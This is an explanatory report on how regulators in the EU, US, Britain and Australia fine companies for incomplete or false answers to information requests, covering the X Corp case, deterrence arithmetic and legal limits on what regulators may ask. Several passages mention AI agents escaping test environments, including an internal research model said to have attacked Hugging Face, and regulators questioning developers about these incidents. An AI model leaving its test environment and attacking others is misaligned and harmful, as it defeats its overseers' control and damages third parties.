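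Britain has the highest maximum fine of the four. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company that fails to answer an information notice properly up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can add daily penalties. Giving false information can also be a crime, and a senior manager the company named as responsible for its answers can be personally liable.

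| Regime | Highest fine for a faulty answer | Daily penalty | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, model providers | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | Mentioned in Article 101, but with no clear power behind it | None under Article 101 |
| US: 6(b) order | No turnover-based fine | $698 in 2025, after notice of default | Yes, for wilful refusals and false statements |
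| Australia: transparency notice | A$687,500 in X Corp's case, at 2023 values | eSafety gives A$825,000; the X Corp judgment did not apply a daily maximum | The notice rules carry civil penalties only |
| Britain: information notice | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Yes | Yes, including for some senior managers |

### X Corp's three years in court

eSafety's notice of 22 February 2023 contained 31 questions and covered just over a year. Most began by asking for a yes, a no or a number, then asked for an explanation. X Corp left five parts blank and only partly answered another 25, although it could have done better by the deadline. The gaps included how quickly staff responded to user reports of abuse material and how the company detected abuse in live video, according to Information Age.

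In October 2023 eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days. It did not pay. X Corp argued that it had no duty to answer because eSafety had sent the notice to Twitter, Inc., which had merged into X Corp two weeks before the deadline. eSafety then asked the Federal Court to impose a penalty.

Wheelahan rejected the merger argument in October 2024, and three appeal judges upheld his ruling in July 2025. If X Corp had won, any recipient might have been able to escape a notice by merging with a sister company before the deadline.

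The company then settled, admitting the contravention at the hearing on 21 May 2026 and agreeing to pay the A$650,000 penalty plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's legal costs. Its lawyer described early 2023 as a time of "change and transition" after Elon Musk's takeover, according to the Associated Press' *Australian judge fines X $465,000 for online safety breach* (2026). The judge still had to decide whether the agreed sum was appropriate. He accepted that the contravention was short, that this was Twitter's first such notice and that answering had taken considerable time and resources, which reduced the penalty to about 95% of the maximum.

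Under section 57 of the Online Safety Act, a company must comply with a notice only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". Without X Corp's admission in the settlement, eSafety might have had to prove, question by question, what the company could have answered in March 2023. Wheelahan noted that this could have led to extensive argument. An AI developer with scattered logs could also claim that it was unable to answer, so a regulator should ask early which records exist.

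Wheelahan wanted the penalty to be "a real deterrent" and more than a cost of doing business, but it is doubtful that it was. Information Age, citing Bloomberg, put X's 2024 revenue at A$3.63 billion, so the penalty equalled about an hour and a half of revenue. By refusing to pay in 2023, the company delayed payment by 31 months and ended up paying A$139,500 more, including the contribution to eSafety's costs but not its own lawyers' fees. The penalty was weak mostly because the legal maximum was low, and the judge could have added only A$37,500.

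The case settled that a merged company must answer, which should make the next case faster. X Corp was back in court in August 2026, but *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (Raper, 2026) was about whether a separate industry standard applied to its service, so the May judgment is still the latest ruling on the transparency notice.

### Nine more penalties

None of the other nine cases concerns a general-purpose AI model. Two are about companies that did not answer on time. Telegram, the messaging service, answered eSafety's questions about terrorist and child abuse material 160 days after the deadline of 6 May 2024. eSafety fined it A$957,780 in February 2025. In July 2026 eSafety also took Telegram to court for allegedly failing to detect and remove pro-terror material, as AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026) reports. Penalties in that case could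 reach A$54.6 million, far more than the fine for the late answer.

4chan, an American message board, did not answer Ofcom's requests for its assessment of illegal content and its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. The company's lawyers said it would not pay. A small daily penalty is unlikely to persuade a company to answer when it rejects the regulator's authority and keeps its staff and assets abroad.

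TikTok and Fenix, the owner of OnlyFans, gave Ofcom wrong figures and later corrected them. Both cases arose under Britain's earlier rules for video-sharing platforms. TikTok supplied data on how many families used its parental controls, then told Ofcom about three months later that the data was wrong. Ofcom had to leave the figures out of a report on child safety and fined the company £1.875 million.

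Fenix told Ofcom that it required further proof of age from anyone its age-estimation software judged to be younger than 23. The threshold was actually set at 20. Fenix learned this from its software supplier in January 2024 and told Ofcom later that month, about a year and a half after its first wrong answer. Ofcom fined it £1.05 million. An AI developer that relies on outside test companies could make the same mistake if it described their settings without checking them.

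The largest fine comes from EU merger control, where companies have to describe a planned takeover before the Commission approves it. In 2014 Facebook, which was buying WhatsApp, told the Commission that it could not reliably match user accounts between the two services. Two years later WhatsApp announced changes that would allow such matching. The Commission found that matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook EUR 110 million in 2017, but the approval of the takeover stood. The fine was less than half of 1% of Facebook's turnover and less than 1% of the $19 billion it had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

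General Electric told the Commission in January 2017 that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine larger than its existing one. Information from a third party showed that the company was already offering customers a much larger turbine. General Electric withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one the following month, and the Commission fined it EUR 52 million in 2019. The false statement was in a merger filing, like one of Facebook's two, rather than in an answer to a question, but the same kind of fine applies to both.

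Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company, failed to disclose a research project during its 2015 takeover by Merck. The project was closely linked to a business that the companies had promised to sell to protect competition, so disclosing the project could have meant giving it up too. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich EUR 7.5 million six years later.

The Eurofield case is closer to an ordinary information request. In September 2025 the Commission fined the artificial turf company and its former parent about EUR 172,000 for an incomplete answer during an antitrust investigation. The fine was small because ceilings based on turnover are low for small firms.

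Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, broke a standing duty to report crashes. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and improve its reporting, and separately paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. This is the only one of the ten cases that led to a criminal penalty.

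| Firm and authority | Fault | How officials learned of it | Sum | Time from answer or deadline to penalty | Did the firm complete or correct the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp, Australia | Incomplete | Read the reply | A$650,000 | 3 years 2 months | Yes, after 37 days |
| Telegram, Australia | Late | Missed deadline | A$957,780 | 9 months | Yes, after 160 days |
| TikTok, Britain | Incorrect | TikTok told Ofcom | £1.875 million | 11 months | Yes, about 7 months late |
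| Fenix, Britain | Incorrect | Fenix told Ofcom after hearing from a supplier | £1.05 million | 2 years 9 months | Yes, after about 19 months |
| 4chan, Britain | No answer | Missed deadline | £20,000 plus £100 a day | About 6 months | Not by the time of the fine |
| Facebook, EU | Incorrect or misleading | WhatsApp announced account matching | EUR 110 million | 2 years 9 months | Not before the takeover went through |
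| General Electric, EU | Incorrect | A third party's information | EUR 52 million | 2 years 3 months | Yes, after about a month |
| Sigma-Aldrich, EU | Incorrect or misleading | The project came to light after approval | EUR 7.5 million | About 6 years | Not before approval |
| Eurofield, EU | Incomplete | During the antitrust investigation | About EUR 172,000 | Under 2½ years | Unclear |
| Cruise, US | Left out a key fact | Video of the crash | $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 criminal fine | About 1 year | Yes, later |

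Officials noticed missing replies and blank answers themselves, usually within days. They learned of most false answers from the firm's own correction, a third party or a later public announcement. A regulator that only reads replies will therefore mainly catch faults that firms don't try to hide.

In at least six of the ten cases, the regulator had the full answer before it imposed any penalty, so the fines themselves did not produce those answers. The threat of a fine may well have helped, because X Corp and Telegram both knew the law allowed one. But 4chan, the only company that still had not answered when it was fined, said it would not pay.

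As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a provider of a general-purpose AI model for how it answered questions about that model. The Commission had no power to do so before August. It reportedly planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened any by 4 December. Facebook's parent, Meta, and the group that owns X now develop such models, but their fines concerned a takeover and child abuse material, respectively.

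### How large a fine would have to be

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer would gain EUR 50 million by withholding an answer, perhaps because a truthful one would delay a profitable release. Officials discover such omissions one time in ten. If the developer cares only about money and keeps the gain even when caught, the fine must exceed EUR 500 million to deter it, so that the expected fine is more than the EUR 50 million gain.

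The AI Act caps fines at 3% of a developer's turnover, so it allows a fine of EUR 500 million only if turnover is at least about EUR 16.7 billion.

| Turnover | Highest possible fine | Expected fine if officials catch 1 in 10 | Share officials must catch to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 60 million | More than 8.3% |
| EUR 5 billion | EUR 150 million | EUR 15 million | More than 33.3% |
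| EUR 1 billion | EUR 30 million | EUR 3 million | No share is enough |
| EUR 300 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 1.5 million | No share is enough |

A smaller developer might also gain less from withholding an answer, and so be easier to deter. But a young company with little revenue and a very capable model could gain a lot from an early release. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is a stronger threat to such a company than a fine.

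Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion pays the maximum fine of EUR 600 million three years later, and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the fine costs it the equivalent of about EUR 451 million today. The expected fine falls to EUR 45 million, less than the gain. Even after a fine becomes final, the European Commission has five years to collect it, and that period is paused while a court suspends payment.

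The Commission would also rarely impose the maximum, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. It could instead try to catch more omissions. If it caught 40% of them instead of 10%, the expected fine for the developer with a turnover of EUR 5 billion would rise from EUR 15 million to EUR 60 million, enough to deter it without any change in the law. Spending on log checks and outside evidence may therefore deter omissions more than raising the maximum fine would, particularly for medium-sized firms.

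Nobody knows what share of violations officials detect, because the ten cases include only firms that were caught. Besides being fined, a developer that is caught may lose customers or face lawsuits.

### Punishment or cooperation

Harsh fines could also make answers worse. An engineer who knows that a wrong number could cost the company EUR 150 million may hand the question to lawyers, who will word the reply cautiously. A reply such as "We identified three incidents within the meaning of the request" is safer for the firm than an open account of 20 events that might count, but officials learn less from it. Fines for incomplete answers encourage fuller ones, but only if the question is precise enough for officials to see what is missing.

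The risk is greatest when a firm discovers its own mistake. In another invented case, a developer finds that it reported three escapes when there were six. It expects a fine of EUR 20 million if it corrects the answer. Keeping quiet carries a one in ten chance of a EUR 150 million fine, an expected cost of EUR 15 million, so it is cheaper to say nothing. If officials promised to limit the fine to EUR 5 million for a prompt correction, correcting the answer would become the cheaper choice.

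Ofcom fined TikTok and Fenix even though both reported their own errors. It had good reasons, since TikTok's wrong data had disrupted a public report and Fenix's error had lasted a long time. Letting every firm off after a correction would also encourage careless first answers, because firms could send a rough figure and fix it only if someone asked. A visible discount on fines for early correction would give firms less reason to stay quiet about errors, while still giving them a reason to check their first answers.

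Leniency also has drawbacks, such as the FTC's long wait for the pharmacy benefit managers' answers. A developer that sees a competitor delay without penalty has less reason to assign its engineers to a prompt reply.

None of the ten cases allows a fair comparison of a firm's answers before and after a fine, so they cannot show whether punishment made later answers more complete or merely more guarded. They do support starting with a quick, specific letter, because X Corp filled the gaps in its answers 29 days after receiving one. If the recipient stays silent after that, another letter is unlikely to help, and a daily penalty large enough to matter would be more useful than a fine imposed years later. The largest fines make most sense for false statements, which are the hardest for officials to detect.

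The AI Act allows the European Commission to treat careless and deliberate faults differently. When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine for correcting an answer voluntarily. Until the Commission publishes a policy on this, a developer that finds an error in its reply cannot know how much reporting it would reduce a fine.

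## Limits on what a regulator may ask

A recipient has a defence against a fine for an incomplete answer if the regulator had no right to ask the question. No court appears to have ruled on a request under the AI Act. The main European rulings come from competition law, which is a useful guide because, like the AI Act, it requires the Commission to give a legal basis, purpose and deadline when it demands information.

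### A clear purpose

In March 2011 the Commission sent HeidelbergCement, a German cement company, a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The company had twelve weeks to answer most of it and asked for another 18. The Commission refused, but said it might allow more time for particular questions if the company gave reasons, and HeidelbergCement then went to court.

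In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a European Commission decision that required a company to answer a long questionnaire. The Commission had said it was investigating import restrictions, market-sharing and price coordination in cement and related products. The court called this explanation "vague and generic", especially given the length of the questionnaire. The Commission may demand only information that could help it investigate the suspicions it has stated. If it states them unclearly, neither the company nor a court can tell which questions are necessary.

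Timing also mattered to the judges. They accepted that officials know little at the start of an investigation, but this questionnaire came more than two years after the first inspections and after several earlier requests. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could describe its purpose broadly in a first request but would have to be more precise in a second or third. When it asked about escaped agents, for example, it already had the companies' disclosures. At that stage, "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would be a risky statement of purpose, and "to assess whether the provider identified and reduced the risk of agents leaving test environments" would be much safer.

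The comparison with competition law is limited because the Commission must identify a suspected infringement in a competition case, whereas Article 91 lets it request information to assess compliance. A court might therefore accept a broader purpose for an Article 91 request. Article 91 also lacks the competition rules' requirement that a binding decision mention the company's right to go to court. A provider could argue that a court can review any request backed by fines, but nobody appears to have tested this.

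The law firm Clifford Chance (2016) expected the cement rulings to restrain the Commission's informal request letters as well as its binding decisions. The Court annulled the decision because it was poorly explained, and so did not decide whether 94 pages of questions were too many. *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (2015), written by one of the Court's advisers in a parallel appeal by another cement company, also dealt with proportionality and self-incrimination.

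HeidelbergCement gained little from winning its case, because the Commission had already closed the cement investigation for lack of evidence in 2015, the year before the judgment. Challenging a request in the EU courts also does not suspend the duty to answer unless a judge orders a suspension, so a developer that sues will normally have to reply while the case is pending.

### Admissions, document searches and legal advice

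In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can make a company supply facts and documents even if they help prove an infringement, but cannot force it to admit the infringement, which the Commission has to prove. The Court struck out questions that would have made Orkem acknowledge taking part in an unlawful agreement, but let the factual questions about meetings stand.

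If courts apply *Orkem* to the AI Act, officials could demand a developer's incident log and ask when each agent escaped, who knew and what they did next. They could not ask, "Why did you fail to assess this risk as Article 55 requires?", because any direct answer would admit the failure. They could get much the same information by asking, "What risk assessment did you carry out before this test, and when?" American companies have even less protection, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not cover corporations.

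Document searches bring in material unrelated to the case. During two investigations of Facebook, the Commission ordered the company to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms, including ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". The company objected that these would catch employees' medical and family information. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the EU's General Court upheld the searches. A safeguard that the court's president had ordered in 2020 helped the Commission's case. It let Meta put documents containing sensitive personal data in a virtual data room, where a few officials examined them with Meta's lawyers present before adding any to the file. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice.

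An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to search engineers' messages from the week of an escape. A request limited to named teams, dates and incidents would be easier to defend than one based on a list of common phrases.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers from the regulator. In *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice protected written communications made for a company's defence if the lawyer was independent and entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers is not protected.

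US law can protect advice from an in-house lawyer, so the European Commission could demand a memo from an American developer that the FTC might have no right to see. Advice from an outside firm in San Francisco would also fail the *AM&S* test, unless a lawyer qualified in Europe gave it. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts in either system. A developer whose lawyers run its incident review may be able to withhold their conclusions, but not the test logs they read.

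### The broad American power and the Line of Business fight

American courts let regulators ask for more. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected when the FTC used section 6(b) to make them report how they were obeying an earlier order against price-fixing. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, holding that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court would have allowed the request even if it came from nothing more than "official curiosity". HeidelbergCement would probably have found it harder to win in an American court.

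A company that receives an FTC order can petition the agency to limit or quash it, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper. The FTC, which wrote the order, also decides the petition. It normally publishes petitions, so a company that objects may draw attention to an inquiry that wasn't public. If the petition fails, the company can still refuse to answer and defend itself when the FTC sues. To win by arguing that the order is too burdensome, the company generally has to show that answering would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business, a test that a federal appeals court set out in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977).

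The largest fight over a sector-wide request took place in the 1970s. Big manufacturers sold many kinds of product but published accounts only for the whole company, so outsiders could not see how profitable each industry was. Under its Line of Business programme, the FTC ordered them to report sales, costs and profits separately for each line. The orders covered 345 companies for 1973 and about 450 for 1974.

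Many of the companies refused. They argued that their accounts did not follow the FTC's categories, that dividing shared costs between products would produce unreliable figures, and that the work would cost too much. They also feared that competitors would see the results. One group won a preliminary injunction in Delaware in 1975, but an appeals court overturned it the next year. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the orders in 1978 (*In re FTC Line of Business Report Litigation*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

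The FTC won the legal argument but did not publish its first report, on 1973, until 1979. It collected figures only up to 1977 and ended the programme in the 1980s, although economists went on using the data to study mergers and profits. A six-year delay would be worse for AI than it was for manufacturing figures, because a developer's answers about its safety tests would by then describe models that nobody uses.

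The companies' complaint about categories was also partly reasonable. If a firm splits one factory's costs between two products, the result depends on the method it chooses. Developers could make the same complaint about splitting a safety team's time between released and unreleased models. A regulator that asks for countable events, such as escapes and test runs, gives recipients less to dispute.

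### Models still in testing

In the EU, the most important open question is whether the AI Act covers models that a developer is still testing. Punto Informatico and Constantin report that some lawyers say it does not. This matters for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI said in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

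The lawyers' best text is Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, shows how three definitions combine to support the same argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before market release. A provider is a firm that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. A developer that has not yet supplied a model could therefore argue that it has no duties for that model.

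A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reports the official's comments, expects this broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

The official names no article in the quoted reply, but may have been thinking of the last part of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. It is hard to describe an agent breaking out and attacking another company as such a trial, and equally hard to say that OpenAI "supplied" a model to Hugging Face by losing control of it.

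Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* contrasts this duty with the research exemption. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission also considers that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run. Once a developer has released a model, officials can therefore ask about tests from before the release. This argument is weaker for a model the developer never releases.

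An unreleased model may still fall under the EU AI Act if its developer uses it in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes testing a model from using it inside the company, for example to write code or train its successor. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that internal models are generally outside the Act unless they fail one of these conditions, while Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal use.

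Pistillo's argument has a gap when the developer is American. Under the Act, a firm puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union". A model used only by engineers in San Francisco may not meet that definition, although it would if staff in Dublin used it. Recitals also cannot override an article, though they can help judges interpret it.

A separate exemption covers models that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory research under controlled conditions from research to develop a product. On that reading, a model that helps build the developer's next commercial model would not qualify. A developer could reply that EU data protection law treats privately funded technological development as scientific research.

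| Provision | What it provides | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before release or use, except testing in real-world conditions | Developers |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models in pre-release research or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Developers |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models made and used solely for scientific research | Developers, if their only purpose is scientific |
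| Recital 97 | Treats some models in a developer's own systems as placed on the market | The Commission, for models at work in-house |
| Article 55 | Requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks from development | The Commission, for models that are or will be on the market |

The Commission therefore has a good case for asking about released models and a reasonable one for asking about models that do regular work inside a company in the EU. Its case is weakest for a research model that left its test environment only by escaping. California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

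OpenAI and Anthropic have answered so far. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. A company that answers avoids the risk of a fine for not answering and can still argue later that the Act does not cover its model. However, officials may use the facts in its answers to show that the Act does cover it.

### Keeping the answers confidential

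A developer must normally answer even if the information is a trade secret, but the law limits what officials may do with it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to keep it secure. It also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

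In the United States, the FTC promised recipients of its chatbot order ten days' notice before disclosing anything they had marked confidential, with exceptions under the FTC Act. The FTC can share the material with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, and it cannot withhold the material from Congress. DLA Piper says the FTC does not use answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, although what it learns can influence which cases it brings later.

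British law is stricter about leaks, and officials who unlawfully disclose information about a business can be prosecuted. Australia gives companies the least secrecy. The published answers from companion services show how much a regulator can reveal without explaining how to defeat a filter.

Security details are more dangerous to leak than ordinary trade secrets. A thief who broke into the AI Office's files could learn about the defences of ten developers instead of one. In May 2026 Politico asked how the Commission would secure its access to advanced models. According to The Decoder, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

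Officials can reduce the danger by collecting less information. To compare developers, they may need only the number of people who can copy a model's weights, the date of the last outside security test and the number of serious faults it found. They could read the full test report on the developer's own systems, much as officials read Meta's sensitive documents in a data room. The report would then be harder to consult later, and the developer could see which pages they opened, but for most security questions the reduced danger outweighs these drawbacks.

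### Small firms and overlapping requests

The same questionnaire takes up a larger share of a small firm's working time than a large firm's. Suppose a full answer takes 500 hours, a little under a third of one person's working year. That is about 3% of all staff time for the year at a company of ten people, and about 0.006% at a company of 5,000.

The AI Act already exempts many open-source developers from keeping technical documentation (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Because Article 91 covers only information necessary to assess compliance, the Commission should not ask exempt developers for that documentation. It can still ask for enough information to establish that the exemption applies.

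Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. That is sensible, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot recall it. But an open-source developer may not know how many people use its model or what for. The regulator should accept "not known" as an answer about downloads the developer cannot trace, and ask mainly about the tests the developer ran before release.

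Large developers face a different burden, because regulators in several jurisdictions can question them at once. In October 2026 the FTC asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, and according to Bloomberg, so did the Commission. The FTC was gathering evidence about consumer protection and the Commission about risk assessment, so one reply would not have satisfied both.

Regulators could still agree on what counts as an escape, what period to cover and how to set out the table of incidents. A developer could then prepare the table once and write separate answers to the other questions. If the shared definition were poor, however, regulators in every country could miss the same incidents. They could limit this risk by treating the common table as a minimum and leaving each authority free to ask for more.

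### Firms abroad and American objections

The AI Act requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must give the AI Office information on request. If a firm ignores both the request and the resulting fine, the EU can cut off its access to the market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That threat is serious for a company with many European customers, but means little to one that, like 4chan, rejects the regulator's authority. A ban also cannot remove an open model that Europeans have already downloaded.

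Chinese developers may face a conflict of laws. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer in Beijing could therefore say it needs permission to send its test logs to the European Commission. The Commission could ask for proof that the developer had applied, and meanwhile request documents held by its European representative. It would be unfair to excuse Chinese firms altogether while fining American ones for the same gaps in their answers.

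Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, because President Trump has complained that the EU targets American companies. AP also reports his anger at recent antitrust fines.

The complaint is weaker as an objection to information requests, because Chinese firms also received the August questions and the FTC itself questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the same kind of incidents. The Commission's later questions about escapes are easier to criticise, because the only known recipients are two American companies. The Commission could answer much of that criticism by sending the same questions to every developer whose agents have escaped, regardless of where the developer is based.
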